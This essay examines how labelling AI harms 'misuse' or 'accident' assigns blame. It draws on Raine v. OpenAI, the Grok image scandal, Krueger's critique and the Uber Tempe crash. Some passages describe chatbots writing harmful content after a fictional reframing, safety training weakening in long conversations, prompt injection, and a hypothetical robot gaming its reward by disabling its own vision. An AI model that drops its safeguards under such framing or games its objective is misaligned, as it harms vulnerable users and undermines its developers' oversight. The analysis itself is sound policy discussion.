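# How dividing AI harms into misuse and accident assigns blame and shapes regulation

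## What misuse and accident mean in discussions of AI risk

Writers on AI risk commonly divide the harms AI can do into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm. In an accident, the system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended. Research agendas, company safety policies and now statutes such as California's SB 53 use this division. Critics object that the choice of word decides who is blamed, because "misuse" focuses attention on the user and "accident" suggests that nobody is at fault. They also object that some harms fit neither category. Defenders reply that a criminal and a faulty program are different problems, and that engineers and courts have to tell them apart.

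An invented case illustrates how much it can matter whether a harm is labelled misuse or accident. A company runs a wellness chatbot on a language model licensed from another firm. A woman recovering from an eating disorder talks to the chatbot most evenings. One night, late in a long conversation, she asks for a ten-day fasting plan. The chatbot refuses, but when she says the plan is for a character in a story, it writes the plan. She follows it and ends up in hospital.

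The company's lawyer might describe this as misuse, because the terms of service forbid using the chatbot for dietary advice and the user made up a story to get around a refusal. An engineer at the firm that built the model might describe it as an accident, because training should have made the model refuse such requests however they were worded, but it stopped refusing, which no one intended. A former employee might describe it as the result of a deployment choice, meaning a company's decision about release, design, safeguards or access, made with some knowledge of the risk. Internal tests had shown that refusals weaken in long conversations, and managers launched the chatbot without a cap on conversation length because a cap would have lost the company subscribers.

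All three accounts can be true at once. They differ in which fact comes first, and so in whether the user, the engineers or the managers have to act. The firm that built the model is usually called the developer, the wellness company that put it into service is the deployer, and the woman is the user.

### The main terms

Researchers mostly use "misuse" to mean use that aims at harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and excludes accidents and incompetent use. Terms of service add a wider sense, in which misuse is use for a purpose the provider forbids. The woman in the invented case misused the chatbot only in this wider sense, because she broke a rule but meant nobody any harm.

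A use of AI can also be harmful without breaking the provider's rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, among malicious uses of AI. A schoolboy who runs a classmate's picture through one causes harm, but he may not break the provider's rules, since the app exists for that purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, would have to exclude his case, because it counts something as misuse only if the user acts "against the intent of the developer". Anderljung and Hazell concede that the concept of misuse is contentious and political, because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful, and they limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

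An accident is commonly defined as harm from an AI system behaving in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. Writers disagree about whether the word also implies that nobody is to blame. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) it does not, since the definition covers cases where designers "are not careful about the learning process". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents more narrowly, as cases where the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. By that definition, the wellness company's launch was not an accident, because the managers had seen the test results. The same passage criticizes AI developers for often choosing to "move fast and break things", which is hard to reconcile with reasonable safety practices.

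Many laws and official reports prefer the word "malfunction" for this category, but a malfunction requires a fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" more broadly, for any unintended harm, and points out that a system can carry out its task well and still cause an outcome its designers wanted to avoid.

Two further terms cover harms that are neither misuse nor accident. Harm from intended operation is harm done by a system that works as its developer or deployer meant it to, with no malicious user. For example, a companion app's makers might tune it to keep people talking, and it might do so until its heaviest users drop their friends. Structural risk arises from the incentives and competition around a technology and would remain even if any single actor behaved better. Suppose every wellness app has dropped its session limits because customers move to whichever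 app allows the longest conversations. A company that restored its limits would lose customers to its rivals, and the number of people harmed would hardly change.

### Two questions in one pair

The terms "misuse" and "accident" mix the question of whether anybody meant harm, and if so, who, with the question of whether the system did what its makers meant it to do. "Misuse" describes intention, "malfunction" describes performance, and "accident" partly describes each. A single event can therefore be both a misuse and an accident, or neither.

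Even the question about intention has different answers depending on whose intention counts. Amodei and colleagues look to the designer. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the "developer or user" intended, which is ambiguous when the two want different things. If a swindler talks a chatbot into writing a scam that its developer trained it to refuse, the system has done what the user intended but not what the developer intended, so the event is both malicious use and a malfunction. Dobbe (2025) made a similar complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, arguing that the previous edition of Bengio and colleagues' report left unclear whose intentions and responsibilities matter when a system malfunctions.

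Setting the two questions against each other gives a small grid.

| Who meant harm or knew of the risk | The system behaved as its developer meant | The system behaved otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The user meant harm | Misuse. A fraudster has a chatbot write an ordinary business letter and sends it to a victim. | Misuse, with a malfunction inside it. A user tricks a chatbot past its safeguards. |
| The developer or deployer meant harm | No name in the pair. A shopping assistant steers customers into hidden fees, as its makers planned. | Accident, if the word fits at all. A bug makes the same assistant charge them twice. |
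| Nobody meant harm, but the developer or deployer knew of the risk | No name in the pair. A companion app holds users' attention at a cost its makers had measured. | Accident, with no word for the knowledge. The wellness company launches with a weakness it has seen in tests. |
| Nobody meant harm or saw it coming | Accident to some writers, but no malfunction. A navigation app finds the fastest route and fills a village street with lorries. | Accident or malfunction. A model fails in conditions that careful testing did not cover. |

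The missing terms all concern the company's conduct. "Misuse" covers a bad user and "accident" covers bad output, but neither term identifies a company that wanted the system to do what it did, or that knew what might happen and went ahead. Below the top row, the left-hand column of the table covers harm from intended operation. The right-hand cell in the third row does have a name, but it shares that name with the innocent case beneath it.

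Other classifications fill some of these cells. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a decision tree of questions about accountability: whether a unified group was behind the technology, whether its creators expected a major effect on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended harm. Creators who expected the risk but did not intend the harm fall under "willful indifference", a branch for companies that let pollution or mental illness happen as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. This branch is close to the third row of the grid. But the tree sorts cases by what the creators expected and intended, so a user's motives do not affect the label. If a stranger finds an unexpected and harmful use for a research prototype, the case falls under "bigger than expected", alongside lab leaks and surprisingly addictive products.

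*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from published work, has a table that classifies risks by who caused the harm and whether they intended it. Among the entries on disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, 68% describe humans acting on purpose. Among those on risks from many AI systems interacting, no combination of cause and intent accounts for as much as a third. But the table groups users and developers under the heading "human", so it cannot distinguish a fraudster from the company whose product he used.

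Structural risk does not fit on the grid, which classifies a single event according to the people nearest to it. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls.

### Where the pair came from

The accident half goes back largely to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and five colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to shift discussion of AI safety from superintelligence to problems engineers could work on immediately. They sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. If its objective mentions only cleaning, the robot may knock over a vase because that is quicker. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. Even with a sound objective,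 it may cause harm while learning, for example by experimenting with a wet mop and an electrical outlet. In each case the remedy is better engineering. The paper mentions misuse in a single line near the end, under the heading "abuse", in a list of related topics such as privacy and fairness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the original problems to real cases to look for what is missed when accidents are explained by design errors.

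*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) addressed misuse. It covered practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, from automated phishing to drone attacks, and distinguished them from the unintended harms studied in the AI safety literature. Two of its 26 authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper. The report set aside some dangers that fit neither category, namely those from mass unemployment and from competition between actors who mean no harm, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety. It called these dangers "real, important, and urgent" but beyond its scope.

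Within a year, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described the division as a prevailing approach in the field and proposed adding a structural perspective. Dafoe had also been one of the 26 authors.

Official reports then added a third category. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set in motion at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the 2026 edition keeps that scheme. Systemic risks, for Bengio and colleagues, come from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and their two examples are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. This overlaps with structural risk without matching it. Competitive pressure on developers, the core of the structural idea, turns up mainly as an obstacle to managing the other risks. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently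 again, for large-scale harm tied to the most capable models.)

Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and the way they sort harms supports the warning. They discuss psychological dependence on products that developers optimised for engagement under malicious use, in a section on manipulation, although no one involved is malicious. They discuss companion chatbots again under systemic risks. Prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack someone else's AI agent, appears in a box in the section on malfunctions. The glossary defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", which returns to the older division into misuse and accident and omits systemic risks.

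### Why the division caught on

The distinction between misuse and accident caught on mostly because it is useful to engineers. Shah and colleagues group risks by the countermeasures they call for, and those depend heavily on which actor, if any, has bad intent. Against a hostile user, a developer can test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, limit access to vetted customers, watch for suspicious requests and stop thieves from copying the model. Vetting customers doesn't help when the user is honest but the model acts against its developer's wishes. In that case, the developer needs to supervise training better and, as a second line of defence, treat the model as a security team would treat an untrusted insider.

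The Google DeepMind researchers split the old accident category in two. Misalignment covers cases where the system "knowingly" goes against the developer's intent, in a deliberately loose sense of the word. Mistakes cover the rest, and ordinary testing and staged release should deal with most of them. The researchers leave structural risks out of scope, partly because a single developer can do little about them. They also do not call this division a categorisation, because real cases mix the areas.

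An even better reason to keep "misuse" and "accident" separate is that work on one problem can make the other worse. A model that faithfully pursues its user's goals will do so for a terrorist as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think that in principle some approaches need not. Nobody could describe that trade-off using one word for both dangers. Restrictions against misuse also block some legitimate requests. Anderljung and Hazell report that the image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

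All this is a good reason to sort countermeasures by intent, but sorting blame the same way needs a further argument. An engineer who learns that a monitor would have stopped the swindler knows what to build next. Whether the company should have built it before launch is a separate question that depends on what the company knew and what the monitor would have cost.

### Four legal terms

Courts use finer distinctions than misuse and accident, with several categories between intending harm and being blameless. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. Recklessness is worse because the defendant knows of a serious risk and consciously disregards it. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm however careful they were, and many legal systems apply some version of this to the makers of defective products. An intervening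 act is a later act by another person that may break the legal chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Judges often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen it.

In the invented case, the wellness company looks negligent if it never ran the tests a careful firm would have run, and closer to reckless if its managers read the results and launched anyway. Under strict liability, the main question would be whether the chatbot was a defective product, and the managers' state of mind would matter much less. The company's lawyer would probably argue that the woman's story about a fictional character was an intervening act. Her lawyer would answer that a wellness company should expect some users with eating disorders to try this.

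## How calling a harm misuse places responsibility on the user

The lawyer for the hypothetical wellness company would begin with the terms of service, the contract users accept when they sign up. The company wrote those terms alone, and the woman with the eating disorder probably clicked past them. They forbid using the chatbot for dietary advice, so she broke the contract by asking for a fasting plan. The lawyer would call this breach misuse and argue that it put her in hospital. That argument draws attention away from the managers' decision not to cap conversation length.

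The terms cannot support every step of this reasoning, though each sounds reasonable. A prohibition is easy to write and leaves the product unchanged, so a chatbot whose terms forbid fasting plans will produce them as readily as before. Terms can also forbid outcomes. If a provider bans any use for self-harm, almost every user who comes to harm that way has broken a rule, regardless of how the product behaved.

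"Misuse" can mean any use that breaks the rules or, more narrowly, use that is meant to cause harm. A breach proves misuse only in the wider sense, but people who hear that a woman misused a chatbot will tend to assume that she meant harm and judge her accordingly. The claim that her breach caused the harm also needs separate evidence. A breach helps to explain a harm only if following the rule would have prevented it, and even then the provider may have failed to do something that would also have prevented it.

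### Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in San Francisco has brought this dispute to court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he talked to it more and more about his distress, and on 11 April 2025 he died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

In the original *Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025), the family's lawyers argued that the death resulted from ChatGPT working as intended, not from an accident. They called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and wrote that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam told it. The design choices they named included a memory that stored personal details, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery, and replies that kept the conversation going. According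 to the *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025, Adam and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

The amended lawsuit added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on purpose. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the family's side, describes this as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) explains that this change could raise the damages. The evidence comes from OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In July 2022 those rules required the chatbot to refuse self-harm content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. It said the assistant should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis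 resources, and that it "should not change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content, which still included copyrighted material, to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

The lawyers describe these changes somewhat more strongly than the documents support. They write that the 2022 rule required refusal of any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a teenager who writes that he feels hopeless may be doing none of these. *News Alert* also describes the ban on encouraging self-harm as downgraded in 2025, but Ostrovsky found that the rules still included the instruction that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI could reasonably argue that a flat refusal leaves a frightened person with nobody to talk to. Jay Edelson,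 the family's lead lawyer, told Ostrovsky that an order to keep talking contradicted the order not to enable harm, and that contradictory rules were bound to cause problems.

Adam's use of ChatGPT rose after the February change. *News Alert* reports that the share of his chats containing self-harm language went from 1.6% in January to 17% in April, while the number of chats grew from a few dozen a day to 300. The lawyers link the rise to the new rules. But if his condition was getting worse, his use might have risen just as much under the old rules, and a single case can't show which explanation is right.

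The claims about testing are harder for OpenAI to answer. The family's lawyers allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on a measure covering self-harm instructions when testers gave it one harmful question at a time. When OpenAI later tested the same model in conversations of several turns, which is how people use a chatbot, the score fell to 73.5%.

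On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company said it had learned this "over time", without giving a date. If OpenAI knew before Adam's death, keeping the product on sale unchanged was a deployment choice. If it found out afterwards, the family would have to show that a careful company would have tested long exchanges sooner.

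### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", the harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*. He allegedly broke the rules by using the chatbot without a parent's permission, using it in connection with self-harm, and getting around its safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued he got around the safety measures by repeatedly disguising his intentions.

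Besides alleging misuse, the lawyers wrote that the full chat history showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). According to the filing, Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Carrier Management reports that the filing also includes Adam's statement that he had asked people around him for help and they had ignored him.

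It would be unfair to treat the sentence about misuse as OpenAI's considered view of the boy. Defendants usually list every defence they may later want, and the string of near-synonyms reads like standard legal drafting. The sentence is conditional, and it allows that his conduct may have caused the harm only "in part", a qualification Tangermann's headline omits. OpenAI's public statement on the case, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), does not mention terms of use. In it, the company complains that the family quoted selectively from the chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders have had to judge the conversations largely from the extracts each side chose.

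Even so, the five expressions in the answer mean different things. Use is unauthorised if the company forbids it, unintended if the company did not want it, and unforeseeable if the company could not have expected it. Whether OpenAI ought to have done more depends heavily on what it could have expected. Its own rules count against it here, because a company that forbids using its chatbot for self-harm has evidently thought of people doing so. OpenAI had also been giving its models instructions on the subject since 2022. It might still make the much narrower claim that nobody could have foreseen this particular course of events.

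The rule about parental permission raises a similar problem. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16. If so, ChatGPT kept responding to him even though it had stored the fact that could make his use unauthorised. Adam could have obeyed the rule by not using ChatGPT, but OpenAI could also have enforced it.

The 100 referrals are good evidence that the safeguards did something, but they also suggest that the system had detected signs of danger more than 100 times. The family's lawyers say that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm content and never ended a conversation. The number of referrals doesn't show whether another referral was an adequate response, because that depends on what else the chatbot told the teenager.

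Edelson replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The reply is right about the long, intimate conversations, since OpenAI had told the model to stay in them. It is less convincing about the exchanges in which, by the family's own account, the chatbot helped Adam plan. OpenAI's rules forbade enabling self-harm throughout that period, so in those exchanges the model was acting against OpenAI's instructions. That would be a malfunction, though perhaps one that OpenAI had reason to expect in long conversations.

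The dispute is still open. California's Judicial Council has grouped the suits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent the Raines. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers at a July 2026 hearing expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift thought the litigation could last for years. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published the same day, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general filed their own cases on 14 October 2026,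 and many of their accusations resemble those that Meta had settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Adam Raine was a child in distress, but the people who used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs around the start of 2026 had no such excuse. Grok is built into X, a social network xAI also owns, where users could reply to a photograph and ask the chatbot to alter it. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children.

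xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so the company could point to a breach. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The warning was fair to those users. It also treated Grok as though it were a neutral channel for pictures that people brought with them, when Grok had made the pictures itself.

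Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened an investigation on 12 January that covered whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service. Two weeks later, the European Commission began examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. Both inquiries concern X's choices about deployment, so X could not answer them by showing that its users had behaved badly.

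xAI's first remedy, on 9 January, was to restrict image generation on X to paying subscribers. That made offenders easier to trace but left the function in place, and the British government objected that it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

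The announcement shows that the company could do something besides punish users, and could do it within a couple of weeks. OpenAI likewise announced parental controls and alerts for parents after the Raines sued. Such later changes do not prove earlier negligence, and many American courts will not admit them as evidence of it, partly because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them.

### When blaming the user is right

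Some users deserve all the blame that the word "misuse" suggests, because they know what they are doing, could stop, and are set on harming someone. Their determination also limits what a provider could have done. A user who will switch to another program after a refusal, or strip the safeguards from a model on their own computer, is hard for any one company to stop.

When a fraudster asks a chatbot for an ordinary business letter, the request looks like millions of honest ones, and the provider could block it only by blocking those too. The provider bears little responsibility because no reasonable safeguard would have caught the letter. The fraudster's bad intentions are not enough to excuse the provider. If he had openly asked for a letter to cheat a pensioner, his intentions would have been just as bad, but the provider would have borne a good deal more responsibility.

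Many of Grok's users were probably less determined, and typed a request under a photograph because other people were doing it. Some would never have bothered to find and learn an image editor. These users are still to blame for what they did to the women in the pictures. But safeguards work best on people who act on impulse, so the provider's choices mattered more here than they would have against a committed stalker.

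Blame is weak for a different reason when the users are minors or people in crisis. Someone in distress may have lost the judgement needed to follow a rule against self-harm. Warnings have the same limitation, since they depend on the user weighing them. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews with 20 long-term users of AI companions and finds that recognising a risk did not stop people from using the product. They tried to manage the harm themselves, for instance by regulating their own use. The paper concludes that "responsibility runs inversely to control", meaning that the company controls the product while the user deals with the consequences when it changes or fails.

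The study is small, and all its participants were adults recruited from Reddit forums about AI companionship, so it cannot show how common these experiences are or how teenagers cope. The formula about control fits companion apps better than fraud, where the user controls a lot. But it explains why "the user knew the risks" is a weaker defence than it sounds when the product's design encourages attachment.

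The case for blaming the user is even weaker when a product invites the use that its terms forbid. Eom and colleagues note that companion companies sell emotional connection while disclaiming responsibility for emotional outcomes. A company that does both is calling it misuse when customers accept what it offered. One rough check is to compare the terms with what the product does by default. If the product readily does something the terms forbid, and nobody at the company has tried to change that, the default is probably better evidence than the terms of what the company was willing to accept. The check counts less against a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which people adopted as a companion although it wasn't sold mainly for that purpose.

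A serious argument against moving responsibility away from users is that providers who expect to answer for everything their users do will watch and restrict all of them. The Raines' lawyers write that a reasonable system would have ended the discussion and alerted the authorities. Doing this for every user would mean scanning people's most private conversations and sometimes sending officials to the home of someone who was only writing a song. Some of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed felt stigmatised by safety features meant to protect them, and participants rejected both banning AI companions and leaving them unrestricted. In its February 2025 rules, OpenAI gave users' autonomy as a reason for loosening restrictions, and autonomy is valuable even when a company also profits from it.

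Terms of use are useful for telling people what uses are prohibited and for giving a provider grounds to close a swindler's account. A provider can rely on them for both purposes without treating a breach as proof that the user was responsible for the harm.

Blaming the user does not reduce the provider's blame. If a clerk at a car-hire desk gives the keys to a man who is plainly drunk, and he runs someone over, the driver is fully to blame for driving and the clerk is still to blame for handing over the keys. How much the clerk is to blame depends on what he could see and how easily he could have refused. An AI provider's blame similarly depends on what it knew about the risk, what it could have done, and how much that would have burdened honest users. The legal doctrines that decide when a user's misuse or intervening act relieves a company of liability also usually require more than a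 breach of contract.

A jury in the Raine case could therefore accept that Adam broke every rule OpenAI cites and still find the company liable. It could also find for OpenAI without blaming him, if it concluded that the safeguards were reasonable for their time or that he would have died even without ChatGPT.

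## Whether calling a harm an accident excuses the company's choices

The engineer in the wellness case would call the fasting plan an accident, because nobody at either company wanted the chatbot to write it. That label leaves out the managers' decision to launch the chatbot despite its test results. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether the label also excuses that decision.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger thinks that calling a harm an accident excuses the company's choices. He argues this in a short blog post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), which is about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning human extinction or something about as bad.

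1. Unless regulators step in, companies will deploy AI recklessly, as they would any technology that can impose large costs on other people.
2. When disaster follows, the people who built and released the system should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did.
3. "Accident" suggests an event that nobody could have predicted.
4. Calling the disaster an accident therefore absolves people who were responsible for it.
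5. "Misuse" doesn't fit either, because it suggests that somebody set out to cause the disaster. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though plenty of people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

He concludes that people should stop dividing AI risk into accident and misuse, at least without caveats. He also argues that neither good intentions nor a failure to predict the particular way the system went wrong excuses a developer.

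Krueger's claim about reckless deployment is a forecast, and he offers little argument for it beyond a comparison with climate change. Most replies challenged his claim about what "accident" suggests. He then added a note saying he objects mainly to using "misuse" and "accident" as a dichotomy, and less to either word alone.

The note makes his position much stronger. Even if "accident" does not suggest innocence, the word still covers harms by careless and careful companies alike, so someone reading a list of AI accidents could not tell which companies had been careless.

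### Whether people get blamed for accidents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that "accident" made him think of a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he took to be how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, later lead author on Google DeepMind's technical safety paper, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months. People call those crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, cited the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which President Carter set up a commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island" whose report assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also imagined a driver who accidentally goes through the front door of an IKEA after shutting his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare.

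These examples show that people can call something an accident and still blame somebody for it. They are weaker evidence of how the word affects a listener who knows nothing else about the event. By the time most people blamed Boeing, investigators had explained what the company had done, but someone who hears about an accident on the first day doesn't have that information. Shah also agreed that "accident" does convey a lack of blame outside the deployment of a product. This exception limits how far his point applies to AI, since some of the disasters Krueger fears could begin inside a laboratory before anyone has released anything.

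Olivier Coutu, another commenter, pointed out that people in road safety are abandoning the word "accident" because it sounds like a child explaining a broken vase. Byrnes answered that the parents would probably say "you should have been more careful", which accepts that it was an accident but still blames the child. He conceded that the child is asking to be blamed much less than for breaking the vase on purpose, and perhaps not at all. By the end, the two mostly disagreed about how much the word reduces the blame.

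So the thread supports a weaker version of Krueger's premise, that calling a harm an "accident" lowers blame without removing it. Even that reduction would benefit a company accused of consciously ignoring a danger. Psychologists have run experiments on how much the wording shifts people's judgement.

Engineers use the word "accident" differently. Erich Grunewald wrote in the replies to Krueger that people in aviation call every such loss an accident, though aircraft makers usually take the risk very seriously. As he recalled it, Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines an accident as roughly an "unplanned and undesired loss". System safety is the discipline of finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, including its machinery, operators and managers. Leveson's definition, as Grunewald gives it, applies whether or not anyone was at fault. An investigator who wants to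 prevent the next crash has good reason to use the word this way, because witnesses talk more freely when nobody is building a case against them. But when the word is used outside the investigation, people who have never heard of system safety take it to mean that nobody was at fault.

### Whether another word would do better

One commenter, Evan Murphy, proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger, who works on communicating AI risk, thought this would backfire. He argued that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" will notice that he doesn't feel reckless and conclude that he isn't at fault. He also thought the discussion would shift from the AI's properties to developers' psychology. Bensinger's own objection to "accident" was that it sounds minor, since people use it for things like a broken plate.

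Bensinger is probably right about how researchers would react, but his objection works much better against Murphy's charge of recklessness than against the charge of negligence. Recklessness in law requires awareness of the risk, so a developer who never considered the danger could honestly deny it. A person can be negligent without that awareness, because someone who feels careful can still fall well short of reasonable care.

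Using either term to name a category of risk also means judging fault before anything has happened. Even a careful company's system might do something terrible, and its safety team has to plan for that.

Byrnes wanted to keep some term to distinguish AI catastrophes that the people who switched the system on didn't want from those they did. In his experience, newcomers assume he means the kind people wanted, even after he has told them 25 times that he doesn't, because rogue software sounds like science fiction. Krueger suggested "unintentional" and told Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident". He also asked Bensinger, who had defended the same distinction, whether "intended" meant that developers sought the outcome or merely that they could have predicted it.

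Byrnes is right that people need to make this distinction, and safety engineering depends on it. But the term "unintended behaviour" would be enough, because it describes what the system did without implying anything about what its makers knew.

Byrnes eventually gave up the division between misuse and accident, though he kept the word "accident". He imagined a war in which generals on each side tell their AI to win, accepting that civilians will die, and the two systems together kill everyone. He would not call this an accident, because both systems did what their operators asked, and he did not want to call it misuse, because neither side was necessarily a bad actor. Krueger thought even this example was too clear-cut, because it would be odd to say that the designers intended everyone to die. He suggested thinking of intentions as "incomplete specifications", which here would mean that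 the generals specified victory and left the rest open.

The two men therefore agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for catastrophic risk, and went on disagreeing about what "accident" connotes. (Shah had a separate worry, that Krueger's preferred word, "structural", blames nobody at all.)

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

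The first explanations concerned Herzberg, the car's software and its driver, Vasquez. The day after the crash, Jenkins (2018) reported in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* that the Tempe police chief, Sylvia Moir, thought video from the car might shift the blame to Herzberg. Moir doubted that a human or an automated driver could have avoided the collision, but she would not rule out charging Vasquez. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* found this combination puzzling. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recall that other commentators blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of self-driving cars.

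Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, stood at the site at the same hour as the crash and found the road much better lit than it looked in the video. A police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data.

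| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each change |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Reclassified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.2 | Registered an imminent collision and held off braking for one second |
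| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on their routes.

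Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act, but the system didn't warn the operator that it was waiting. If the danger remained after a second, the car would brake hard only if braking within Uber's preset limits could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed gently and sounded the alert, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

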